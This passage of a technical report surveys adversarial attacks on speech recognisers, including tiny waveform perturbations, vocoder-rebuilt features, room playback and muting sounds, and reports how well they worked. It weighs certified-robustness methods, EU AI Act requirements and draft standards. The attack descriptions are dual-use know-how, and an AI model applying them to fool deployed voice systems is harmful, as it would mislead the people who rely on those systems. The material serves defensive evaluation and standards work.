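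Carlini and Wagner conceded that the measure might be imperfect, but argued that a small enough perturbation would be imperceptible anyway. They did not show that −31 dB is small enough, and when Qin and colleagues later tested the attack, listeners reported noise in 66% of the altered clips. Later work kept the scale, including *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (2022), which uses it to report how loud its noise is. Carlini and Wagner's average perturbation in 2018 was 49 dB, or about 280 times, larger than PROVER's −80 dB digit certificates allow.

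Other papers use decibels differently. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2021), a paper about vocal masks that shares its main title with the 2018 paper, compares the intensity of the altered recording with that of the original. Taken literally, its formula gives about 0.04 dB for noise with a tenth of the speech's amplitude. The paper describes most of its distortions as negative, so its figures probably measure the added sound alone, but its decibel measure still differs from the 2018 paper's.

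Even on a single scale, a perturbation's size is a poor guide to the damage it does. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) scaled 1,000 recordings to a peak of 1 and limited the change to each sample. They tested the base version of Whisper on these recordings with either random noise or an attack added, both within that limit. The model's WER on clean speech was 5.25%.

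| Limit on each sample | Limit relative to peak | WER, random noise | WER, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −80 dB | 5.28% | 6.75% |
| 0.001 | −60 dB | 5.21% | 38.46% |
| 0.005 | −46 dB | 5.51% | 76.78% |
| 0.02 | −34 dB | 6.14% | 95.52% |

A difference in energy cannot explain the gap in harm between attacks and uniform random noise. An attack can have up to 4.8 dB more energy than the noise under the same limit, but noise at 0.02 did far less harm than an attack at 0.001. The damage also depends on the model. At a limit of 0.001, the attack raised the WER of another recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, only from 3.94% to 10.06%. These attacks only had to cause errors, which is easier than making the model output a chosen sentence.

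### Speech rebuilt from altered features

In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered speech features instead of adding noise to recordings. They converted each recording into the features of WavLM, a pretrained speech model, and changed those features by up to 10% of their overall L2 norm. They then rebuilt the speech with a vocoder, which is software that turns features into sound.

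The rebuilt speech raised the WER of Whisper-small from 4.75% to 75.43%. The strongest attack that adds noise did slightly better, at 78.84%, but lost most of its effect on four versions of the model that had been trained on attacked recordings (adversarial training). On those versions, it produced a WER of 30% to 39%, compared with 67% to 71% for the rebuilt speech. When Liao and colleagues removed the attack's objective and kept the rest of the process, the WER was only 6.6%, so rebuilding does little damage by itself.

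The attack also worked on models it was not designed against, producing a WER of 52.96% on Whisper-large and about 40% on two recognisers with other architectures. The Chinese results are harder to trust because, with one defence, the character error rate was 27.67% on clean speech but only 5.96% under a different attack, even though an attack should not improve the transcripts.

Ten volunteers each compared 100 altered recordings with the originals and judged 86% of the pairs indistinguishable. When volunteers typed out the altered speech, their WER was 5.47%. The speech was clearly still intelligible, but it is less certain that the changes were inaudible, because Liao and colleagues do not report how often the volunteers heard a difference between two identical clips. In Qin and colleagues' test, that happened 15% of the time.

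The paper gives no waveform distance for this attack. A vocoder of this kind does not normally reproduce the phase of the original. If the two waveforms have equal energy and unrelated phases, their difference has 1.4 times the amplitude of the speech, for an SNR of −3 dB. Such a change lies outside any useful L2 or L-infinity ball, and outside the masking-weighted ball at 0 dB. A log-mel ball with a large radius might contain it. In the one example the paper analyses, the two mel spectrograms have a correlation of 0.97, but a correlation does not limit the largest change to a single feature.

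There are two obstacles to using a ball around the WavLM features, which seems the natural choice because the attack defines its own limit that way. First, the recogniser receives sound rebuilt from the attacker's features, and converting that sound back into WavLM features may give different ones that fall outside the ball. Second, the ball is too large for smoothing. WavLM's large version produces 50 frames of 1,024 numbers a second, so the smoothing penalty for one second is about 47 dB. With 10,000 unanimous votes, certifying a 10% change would require noise about seven times as strong as the features.

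### Deleting quiet components

*Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) describes attacks that remove low-energy components of a recording's spectrum. The perturbation is the removed sound with its sign reversed. If the removed components hold 1% of the energy, the SNR is 20 dB, and the perturbation is far outside any L2 ball certified for speech so far.

Log-mel distance handles the deletion of quiet components badly, because emptying a quiet band sends its logarithm towards minus infinity. The masking-weighted ball does better, because deleting a component below the masking threshold changes the signal by less than the threshold. But a low-energy component is not always masked. A soft "s" before a loud vowel has little energy and is still audible, so deleting it would move the signal outside the ball.

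In the simplest version, the attacker applies one Fourier transform to the whole clip and deletes every component below a single cutoff. A one-second clip with 16,000 samples has 8,001 frequency components, so there are at most 8,002 possible results, including the untouched clip. A developer could run the model on all of them and get an exact proof with about as much computation as one smoothing certificate requires. The proof would not cover an attacker who chose a separate cutoff for each sound in the word.

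### Playback through a room

Carlini and Wagner's adversarial examples stopped working when played through a loudspeaker. In a room, echoes reach the microphone at different times and overlap with the direct sound. The attack in *IMPERIO* (Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020) allows for a wide range of simulated rooms. It was tested on Kaldi, a recogniser that combines a neural network with a separate search for the most likely words. Schönherr and colleagues made 20 examples for each setting and counted those that produced the exact target text when played in a real room. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in the paper is an average over short segments.

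| Simulated echo | Masking thresholds used | Average SNR | Exact successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 samples | No | 7.6 dB | 5 of 20 |
| 512 samples | Yes | 11.5 dB | 0 of 20 |
| 8,192 samples | No | 3.2 dB | 2 of 20 |
| 8,192 samples | Yes | 5.5 dB | 2 of 20 |

At 5.5 dB, the noise has roughly half the amplitude of the speech, so these attacks were far louder than the file-based attacks. One example made without masking thresholds still worked with the loudspeaker outside the office and the door open. The general attack had more successes than the one fitted to the room for speech, five against two, but fewer for music and birdsong. Schönherr and colleagues report that the general attack is better, but 20 examples are too few to show a difference. The rebuilt speech of Liao and colleagues survived playback much better, though their attacker did not need the transcript to be a particular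 sentence. Recorded by smartphones, it produced a WER of 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for clean speech played the same way.

Playing a recording in a room moves it outside every waveform ball, even without an attacker. In the main test room, the loudspeaker stood about 3 metres from the microphone, which delays the sound by about 139 samples at 16,000 samples a second. Delaying a 1,000 Hz tone by just one sample produces a difference signal with 39% of the tone's amplitude, which is just outside the masking-weighted ball at 0 dB, although nobody would notice the delay. Log-mel features barely change with such a short delay, but echoes change them too by spreading energy into later frames. A perturbation set that covered room effects would also have to cover the attacker's added noise.

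### Sounds before the speech

Some attacks add a short sound before the speech and leave the speech itself unchanged. Liao and colleagues used an earlier attack of this kind, Muting Whisper, for comparison. Its 0.64-second sound, with an amplitude setting of 0.02, raised Whisper-small's WER to 99.52%. The four versions with adversarial training had a WER of about 6% under the same attack, close to the result for clean speech. Nobody had adapted the sound to these versions, so the result is weaker evidence for the defences than it looks.

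Strictly, no norm applies to this change, because the altered recording is 10,240 samples longer than the original. A developer can make the lengths match by certifying the original with 0.64 seconds of silence added at the start. If 0.02 is the peak of the added sound, an L-infinity ball of radius 0.02 then contains it, but that radius is 200 times the −80 dB limit in PROVER's digit test. Silence masks nothing, so the masking-weighted ball excludes the added sound unless it is below the hearing threshold.

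That exclusion is right if the claim concerns inaudible changes, but a listener may hear a faint noise before the speech and ignore it. To cover such sounds, a proof would need a set of allowed changes like those used for image patches, one that includes any change within a limited stretch of the recording. Cutting the recording at the first word would remove the sound, but an attacker could then attack the software that finds the first word.

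### Codecs as a defence

Prescott and colleagues passed recordings through a codec before transcription, hoping compression would discard the perturbation. Each code in a neural codec corrects what the previous ones missed, so a developer can choose how much detail to keep. The first of two attacks ignored the codec, while the second accounted for it with a standard approximation and had a perturbation limit five times as large. The table gives Whisper's WER.

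| Codec | Attack ignores codec, limit 0.001 | Attack allows for codec, limit 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 19.6% | 59.2% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 21.9% |
| EnCodec (neural) | 10.5% | 7.1% |
| DAC (neural) | 11.1% | 7.0% |
| Mimi (neural) | 8.9% | 7.0% |

Without a codec, attacks at these two limits gave 38.5% and 76.8%, so the neural codecs look excellent by comparison. The last three rows should still worry a developer, because a larger attack designed with the defence in mind should not do less damage than a smaller one designed without it. The standard approximation probably gives the attacker poor directions because it leaves out how the codec picks its codes.

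Prescott and colleagues then tested a third attack, which takes the choice of codes into account. It did substantially more damage at low and medium levels of detail, and it largely removed a pattern in the first results, where a medium level had seemed the safest. A developer who had chosen the codec setting based on the first attack's results would have optimised for an attacker who knows nothing about the codec. Even the third attack is not a worst case, because the researchers used one fixed schedule for it and did not tune it to each codec.

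### Certificates for transformations

A perturbation can change a waveform greatly and still be simple to describe. Turning up the volume by 4 dB produces a perturbation with an SNR of 4.7 dB, but a single number specifies it. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) uses this simplicity to certify image classifiers against blur, shifts, rotation, and changes in brightness and contrast. The attacker chooses only the transformation's setting, so the defender adds random noise to that setting instead of to the pixels and takes a vote among the resulting predictions.

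The simplest proof requires that applying the transformation twice is the same as applying it once with another setting. Li and colleagues call such transformations resolvable. When the settings add, as they do for volume in decibels, adding Gaussian noise to the setting gives the usual smoothing radius, σ · Φ⁻¹(p), in decibels. With σ at 3 dB and 10,000 unanimous votes, the guarantee covers changes of up to about 9.6 dB in either direction. The penalty for long recordings disappears because the noise changes only one number, the volume setting.

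*Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) proved a guarantee of this kind for any transformation whose settings add when it is applied repeatedly, and tested its methods on images. Applied to speech, such a guarantee could cover much larger changes than a waveform ball does. A 4 dB change in volume, measured as a waveform perturbation, is more than 1,000 times as large as the median radius of the strongest keyword certificates. But Park and colleagues point out that scaling every recording to the same RMS level removes the gain before the classifier receives it, so a model with that front end is immune to volume changes without any vote, apart from the effects of clipping and rounding.

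The next table applies the same test to other audio changes. Its entries follow from the definitions, not from experiments.

| Change | Settings | Do two changes make one of the same kind? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 1 | Yes, decibels add | Clipping and rounding |
| Delay | 1 | Yes, for whole samples | Fractions of a sample need interpolation |
| Equaliser with 64 bands | 64 | Yes, decibels add in each band | The bands share one radius |
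| Echo in a simulated box-shaped room | 10 | No | Small movements change the waveform a lot |

Delay may not need smoothing, because there are only 1,601 whole-sample delays between zero and a tenth of a second, and a developer can test each one. For the equaliser, a radius of 9.6 dB would allow a change of 9.6 dB in one band or 1.2 dB in all 64, which might cover the difference between two similar microphones.

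Echo is the hard case, for a reason that image rotation illustrates. Rotating a picture by 15 degrees twice does not give quite the same pixels as rotating it once by 30 degrees, because software has to interpolate between pixels. Li and colleagues therefore rotate the picture to many sample angles, certify an L2 ball around each result, and prove that the picture rotated to any angle in between falls inside one of the balls. They certified 30.4% of ImageNet pictures against any rotation of up to 30 degrees this way.

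The same method could in principle cover the ten settings that Schönherr and colleagues use to describe a room: three dimensions, two positions with three coordinates each, and the time the echo takes to fade. But the L2 balls available for speech are very small. At 65.92 dB, the median for the strongest keyword certificates, a 1,000 Hz tone leaves the ball if the microphone moves about 0.03 millimetres towards the loudspeaker. Covering one metre in that direction would take about 18,000 sample positions, and the other nine settings would need sampling too. Handling the overall delay separately would help with the direct sound but not with the reflections, whose delays change by different amounts. Real rooms also contain furniture and people, which the ten settings leave out.

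Later methods cover more transformations. *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to some that are not resolvable, and *General Lipschitz* (2023) gives a numerical procedure for combinations of resolvable ones, which might suit a recording that is both louder and delayed. These methods do not replace the ball, because a proof about volume does not cover an attacker who also adds a faint perturbation unless it treats the two changes together, as Li and colleagues do for rotation, brightness and a small L2 change.

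### Successful and failed attacks

A single successful attack disproves any robustness claim whose perturbation set contains it. To disprove a claim about inaudible noise, the researcher must also show that people do not hear the change. Liao and colleagues showed conclusively that the model failed, but their listening test leaves some doubt about whether people hear the change.

A failed attack does not show that untried attacks would also fail. In 2018, Carlini and Wagner's adversarial examples stopped working when played through a loudspeaker, and they correctly expected later researchers to overcome this. The second codec attack failed because of the attacker's approximation, but a developer could easily have attributed the failure to a property of the codec.

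Attacks are also useful for checking certificates. If an attack succeeds inside a certified radius, the proof or its code contains a mistake, or the certificate is one of the few that are wrong because of sampling. Shamsaie and Modarressi's −26 dB budget would be worth checking this way, because it relies on an estimate and none of the attacks they report were that quiet.

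## What laws and standards ask for, and what a certificate can support

The main laws and standards on AI robustness set no limit on adversarial noise in speech and specify no distance metric for measuring it. The EU AI Act requires some voice systems to resist adversarial examples and leaves the details to standards. Those standards mostly let the organisation that builds or tests the system choose the perturbation set. A certificate can still serve as evidence, but only if the supplier publishes exactly what it covers.

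### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, treats accidents and attacks separately. Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in the system's surroundings. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the measures under paragraph 5 must address, "where appropriate", "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The Act calls these adversarial examples or model evasion.

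This description depends on the attacker's purpose, whether or not the attack is audible. It covers a loud hiss, a rebuilt voice or a sound played before the speech, so a proof about a small ball around the waveform addresses only a fraction of the attacks it includes. The article specifies no distance, decibel figure or maximum success rate and does not require a proof. Under paragraph 2, the Commission encourages benchmarks and measurement methods. Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires those instructions to include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested.

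*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) sets out to relate these legal terms to those used in machine-learning research. Speech offers an example of the mismatch: traffic noise comes under paragraph 4, while a perturbation that an attacker has optimised to sound like traffic comes under paragraph 5, even if both have the same SNR.

Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists the uses that normally put a system in this class:

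| Voice system | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Identifies people from their voices at a distance, without their active involvement | High-risk where the law permits it |
| Infers emotions from speech | High-risk, and banned at work and in education except for medical or safety reasons |
| Infers sensitive characteristics from a voice in order to sort people into groups | High-risk, and banned for some characteristics |
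| Classifies emergency calls or sets their priority | High-risk |
| Analyses recorded job interviews to select candidates | High-risk |
| Confirms that a caller is the customer they claim to be | Excluded from the biometric category |
| Detects command words in a home assistant | Not listed |

The exclusion covers biometric verification whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. Its use of biometrics therefore does not bring a bank's voice login under Article 15, even though the login is an obvious target for attackers. Article 6 also exempts some listed systems that perform narrow tasks without significant risk. A program that only transcribes job interviews for a human reader might qualify, although a transcript that drops "not" from an answer could lead to a candidate's rejection. A home assistant comes under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets general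 security requirements for connected products but no limit on adversarial noise.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that this date covers biometrics, and gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside products under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The legal text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page shows the same two dates.

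### European standards in preparation

JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards for the AI Act. Once a standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, reached public enquiry on 7 May 2026, with publication planned for 12 January 2027. It defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation" compared with a typical or expected input that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. The definition gives no measure for "small". Liao and colleagues' rebuilt speech changed the features slightly but probably changed the waveform enormously. Whether or not that counts as small, the speech would come under the draft's wider term "model evasion", which covers attacks that alter a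 system's correct behaviour on specific inputs.

The draft has clauses on adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria. Its introduction disclaims guarantees against all possible attacks. It also lets a provider use another measure in place of a technique that is not reasonably attainable, if the provider justifies the substitution in the technical documentation. The developer of a large speech recogniser could plausibly say that certification is not reasonably attainable and offer attack tests instead.

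The robustness standard is further behind, and its number seems to have changed. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (2025) covers accuracy and robustness as Part 2 of the series, and comments on it closed on 6 January 2026. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* instead lists Part 2 as a standard on transparency. An entry from DIN, the German standards institute, also titled *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists a new Part 5 on robustness with a start date of 4 August 2026. Another DIN entry gives Part 2 its old title but an abstract about transparency. The committee has probably split the old draft, though none of these entries explains the change. If it did, the separate robustness project began only 16 months before the Annex III date.

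In the meantime, the Spanish AI agency AESIA offers a non-binding robustness guide, which refers readers to the accuracy and robustness draft by its old number.

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) criticises the planned standards for not specifying which aspect of performance must stay stable, which perturbations the system must withstand and where it operates. It argues that robustness means little without these details, which the standards omit because they are meant to cover all AI systems. The paper proposes several layers of standards, each more specific to the context than the last. A speech layer could specify the sampling rate, the volume setting and the formula for SNR.

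### International documents

The closest match to robustness certificates is ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in August 2023 (ISO/IEC, 2023). It describes how to use formal methods (mathematical proof techniques) on neural networks. The assessor builds an exact model of the system, writes the requirement as a mathematical statement, and applies a method that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. In one example, the assessor checks whether changing a single pixel would change the label "car". In another, the label must stay the same for every rotation of the picture within 5 degrees.

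These are perturbation sets, but the standard offers them as examples, not as requirements for every system. It also distinguishes local properties, which concern one test input, from global ones, which concern all possible inputs. A global property requires valid ranges for the input values, and ISO/IEC note that these are harder to define when individual values have no meaning on their own. This is true of a waveform, where limiting the value of the 8,000th sample does almost nothing to ensure that the recording is speech.

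The draft of Part 3 (ISO/IEC, 2025) covers statistical methods. It suggests testing a recogniser designed for the German of Germany with distant background speech, a poor microphone and speakers of Austrian German. The organisation has to set its thresholds before the assessment and justify them. For attacks, the draft proposes measuring the misclassification rate under a "fixed maximum input perturbation", but doesn't specify the maximum or the norm.

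Under the same draft, assessors should use methods that estimate the smallest harmful perturbation from a local Lipschitz constant only to compare models, not to assess them in absolute terms. This advice would apply to Emmanouilidis and colleagues' estimated radii for images. The draft also allows an assessor to estimate the probability of a failure and compare it with a critical value chosen in advance, much like the 1% limit in the fake-voice experiments.

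Three more documents are relevant to speech: a guide to attacks from NIST, a security standard from the European telecommunications body ETSI, and an ISO/IEC standard for testing biometric systems.

| Document and status | Perturbation set | Audio | Who chooses the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-2, published August 2023 | Examples only | Its definition of a time series fits a waveform | The assessor, in the requirement |
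| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, draft of December 2025 | A fixed maximum, with no norm | Speech recognition examples | The organisation, before testing |
| NIST AI 100-2 E2025, voluntary guide, March 2025 | Describes several, prescribes none | Includes attacks on speech | Nobody, because it is a taxonomy |
| ETSI EN 304 223, version 2.1.1, December 2025 | None | Not treated separately | The organisation, from its risk assessment |
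| ISO/IEC 30107-3, second edition, January 2023 | None; testers group attacks by type | Applies to voice biometrics | The buyer or certification scheme |

ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers presentation attacks, in which someone presents a false sample to a sensor, such as a recording played into a microphone. The tester builds several types of attack and reports the share of each type that the detector accepts as genuine, along with the share of genuine users it rejects. An adversarial recording played through a loudspeaker could be one of those types. Feeding the same file directly into the phone's software bypasses the microphone, so the standard doesn't cover it. Reporting each type separately is good practice for speech attacks in general, because an average can hide one attack that nearly always works.

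### Listening tests with an official procedure

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) has published listening-test procedures for decades. These procedures could make studies of adversarial noise much easier to compare, but none contains a decibel limit that a verifier could use.

BS.1116-3, from 2015, is the best fit because it is designed for small impairments. An expert listener hears a known original and two other versions, one of which is the original again, and grades both on a five-point scale where the top grade means "imperceptible". The recommendation also sets requirements for the room and equipment, and researchers check whether each listener can tell the hidden original from the altered version. This addresses some weaknesses of online tests, though a small test would still miss many audible differences.

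BS.1534-3, also from 2015, uses a scale from 0 to 100 to compare recordings of intermediate quality. Schönherr and colleagues used this design for their quality test. A score of 90 means excellent quality, but the recording may still have a faint hiss. P.800, from 1996, is for telephone speech. In its simplest method, listeners rate overall quality without an original to compare, so the method cannot establish that a difference is inaudible. In another, listeners hear the original first and can answer "degradation is inaudible".

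Researchers could use BS.1116 to calibrate a perturbation set. They might generate attacks at several levels below a masking threshold, test each level, and choose the highest one at which listeners reliably fail to hear a difference. Calibration would still require choosing the recordings, playback levels and acceptable detection rate. It would also require searching for the most audible perturbations at the chosen attack level, because the set includes perturbations that were not played in the test.

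### Certificates and security

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". They first argue that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different label, whether or not the current label is right, so a system can certify a label that an attacker has already changed. Their example is a classifier that returns the same label for every input, always with 75% of the votes. Under the smoothing formula, this classifier certifies every recording at a radius of about 0.67σ.

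Publishing certificates can also help an attacker by showing where no adversarial examples exist, which narrows the search. Cullen and colleagues therefore want developers to share certificates only with people they trust. This seems reasonable for the certified radius of an individual recording, but certified accuracy over a whole test set reveals much less, and buyers need it to compare products.

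An attacker can also choose changes that the certificate's norm doesn't capture well. The paper proves how quickly a guarantee shrinks when it is converted from one norm to another, and adds that the usual norms are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. For speech, playback in a room creates the same problem. The paper's main concern is that organisations may neglect other protections once they believe a model is guaranteed to be safe. It compares this to companies' use of privacy guarantees in advertising.

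The first argument is strong for live recordings but much weaker for a test set, where the assessor knows the correct labels. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, so the constant classifier would score about 8% on a balanced test with 12 keywords. The argument is also slightly overstated for live recordings, because an L2 certificate rules out a perturbation smaller than its radius as the cause of the output. However, known attacks on speech use perturbations far larger than that.

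A developer who reports that 90% of test clips are correct and certified does not have to lower that figure when a better attack optimiser appears, as they might with a figure from attack tests. An assessor can rerun the certification program, and the developer can compare versions to catch an update that reduces certified accuracy before customers receive it.

Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement, but they object to how people present it. They ask for "constrained assurances tied to specific threat models, perturbation bounds, and data distributions", which a carefully worded claim can provide.

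### A sample claim for a keyword spotter

The numbers in this claim are invented, but Park and colleagues' keyword results make them plausible:

> On 900 of 1,000 test clips, version 4.2 of the keyword spotter chose the correct label out of 12 and had a certificate at an SNR of 70 dB. The input is a one-second waveform of 16,000 samples, which the software scales to an RMS level of 1 without clipping. Each certificate covers every change to this scaled waveform with an L2 norm below 0.040. The spotter is a smoothed classifier with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.02. Each certificate used 10,000 noisy copies and has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The results apply only to the 32-bit build tested on 1 September 2026.

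The wording follows Park and colleagues' reporting rule and adds the noise level, the number of copies, the failure probability and the version. A reader can check the figures against each other. A 16,000-sample clip with an RMS level of 1 has an L2 norm of √16,000 ≈ 126.5, and a perturbation 70 dB below it has a norm of 0.040. This norm is 2σ, so the certificate requires a lower bound on the vote share of at least 97.7%. To reach that bound, about 9,820 of the 10,000 copies have to agree.

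Since each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the developer should expect at most about one false certificate in the whole test. A buyer who wants 99.9% confidence that all 1,000 are valid can require that each have at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. That raises the necessary vote only slightly, to about 9,840 copies. The 90% figure also has a margin of error of about two percentage points because the test used only 1,000 clips, and it applies only to recordings like those in the test.

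An attacker adds the perturbation before the software sets the volume, so the software measures the level of the altered clip. At 70 dB this barely matters, because rescaling can increase the distance between the two clips by at most about one part in 80 million.

The certified changes are tiny, but ordinary sound files can represent them. Suppose a word's loudest sample is eight times its RMS level and fills the range of a 16-bit file. The radius is then 164 steps. Moving every sample by one step gives a norm of only 126, so the claim covers all such changes, unlike PROVER's certificates for 35 words. If the same word fills only a quarter of the range, the radius is 41 steps and no longer covers a one-step change to every sample.

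The claim leaves several important things unproved:

- It does not cover all inaudible noise. If speech plays at 60 dB in a room, the certified perturbations have an average level below −10 dB, too quiet to hear as a steady sound. A loud tone can hide a perturbation with more than 1,000 times that amplitude.
- It gives little protection during pauses. A keyword spotter listens continuously, and its software amplifies a second of quiet room noise to the same RMS level as speech. If the room noise is at 30 dB, the certificate covers only perturbations below −40 dB, and an attacker who wants to trigger the device can wait for such a moment.
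- An attacker who stays inside the radius may still be able to silence the device by forcing it to abstain.
- Echo, delay and other changes from playback in a room can fall outside the ball.
- A build with lower numerical precision needs its own test. ISO/IEC warn in the draft of Part 3 that adapting a network to specific hardware can affect its robustness.

This evidence does not support the developer's intended claim that no inaudible noise can change the assistant's output. It would be close to the truth to say "No change quieter than 70 dB below the clip altered the label on 90% of our test clips", but the developer would also need to state the volume setting and the failure probability.

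### How to report a larger number

Cullen and colleagues point out that a radius of 2 means little to a user who does not know how far apart ordinary inputs are. In the sample claim, two unrelated clips are typically about 179 apart, roughly 4,500 times the certified radius. A supplier who finds 0.040 unimpressive can enlarge it simply by changing the units:

| How the software stores the clip | Certified L2 radius | SNR |
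|---|---|---|
| Loudest sample at 1 | 0.005 | 70 dB |
| RMS level of 1 | 0.040 | 70 dB |
| 16-bit steps, loudest sample at full scale | 164 | 70 dB |

All three rows describe the same recording, perturbations and proof, so a buyer who knows the SNR will not be misled. Certificates for log-mel features are harder to compare because they have no corresponding SNR. With a σ of 0.02 and 10,000 unanimous votes, the radius around the features is 0.064. If the features are natural logarithms, converting them to decibels multiplies every value by 4.34. When the supplier scales the noise by the same factor, the reported radius rises to 0.28, although the classifier has not improved.

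The supplier might also find that the network tolerates more noise in the features. With a σ of 0.5 on the natural-log features, unanimous votes would give a radius of 1.6, which is 40 times the figure in the sample claim. But the certificate with the larger radius can miss a change that the other covers. For example, raising the inaudible hum from 40 to 20 dB below the hearing threshold moves a log-mel feature by 4.6, which is outside the feature ball. If the hum is at 1,000 Hz and speech in the recording plays at 60 dB, the change has an SNR of more than 75 dB, so it lies inside the waveform ball.

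A standard could prevent this by requiring any claim about sound to state its limit on changes to the waveform. A supplier who certifies features would then have to prove how much a change in the waveform can alter those features. Such proofs are difficult. Shamsaie and Modarressi's conversion from latent frames back to sound, for example, relies on an estimate that some of their own recordings exceeded.

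### Three options for a standard

A committee that wanted to set a requirement for speech could choose a fixed waveform ball, a masking-based set, or attack tests with listeners.

| | Waveform ball | Masking-based set | Attacks and listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the committee must fix | SNR, clip length and volume setting | Masking model, playback level and safety margin | Attacks, effort, listening procedure and pass mark |
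| What a pass would establish | A proof for very faint changes | A proof for changes the model predicts to be inaudible | Resistance to the attacks tried |
| Readiness | Usable for short commands | No hard guarantee at a useful size | Usable for any speech system |
| Main weakness | Leaves out most inaudible changes | Depends on an imperfect model of hearing | A new attack may succeed |

The waveform ball is the easiest definition to enforce. An assessor could require a certified accuracy of 90% at 70 dB and rerun the certification program to check it. But researchers would be choosing 70 dB because they can prove robustness at that level, and known attacks on speech recognisers have used noise 30 to 40 dB louder. A standards committee would also need a separate limit for each length of recording, because smoothing gives weaker guarantees for long recordings and a single limit would favour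 short commands over dictation.

A masking-based set comes closer to what the public would understand by "inaudible". The MPEG-1 audio standard, ISO/IEC 11172-3, already describes two models of hearing in an informative annex. The committee could adopt one, fix its settings and calibrate the safety margin with BS.1116 tests. Suppliers would then have a precise limit but no way to prove robustness up to it, because the best attempt so far reaches only an estimated 26 dB below the masking threshold. A mandatory limit near the threshold would rule out every product or, more likely, push suppliers towards weak conversions like the one from latent frames.

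Attack tests are the best fit for current speech systems, including transcription and dialogue systems. An independent tester with full access to the system would look for the quietest successful perturbation on each of several hundred recordings. If one attack failed on all 300 recordings in a random sample, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence that it would succeed on fewer than 1% of similar recordings. That figure would apply only to the attack and effort the tester used, so the tester would have to repeat the test as attacks improve.

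Listeners need to hear only the attacks that succeed, which keeps the cost of testing down. If a system fails only under obvious noise, a short test can show this. In a 20-trial test that requires 15 correct answers, listeners who identify the altered clip 90% of the time would pass about 99% of the time. Showing that a successful attack is practically inaudible takes far more trials, around 600. If a supplier and a tester who wants to fail the product disagree about whether a listener would notice the noise, the committee could put the burden of proof on either of them, and whoever bears it will lose most of the doubtful cases.

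Suppliers can report the waveform certificate alongside these tests without a pass mark. Those selling keyword spotters and other short-command systems would publish it at the same SNR and clip length so that buyers could compare versions. For a large recogniser, 10,000 passes per recording may cost more than such a weak guarantee is worth, and the supplier would probably do more good by spending the money on a better attacker.
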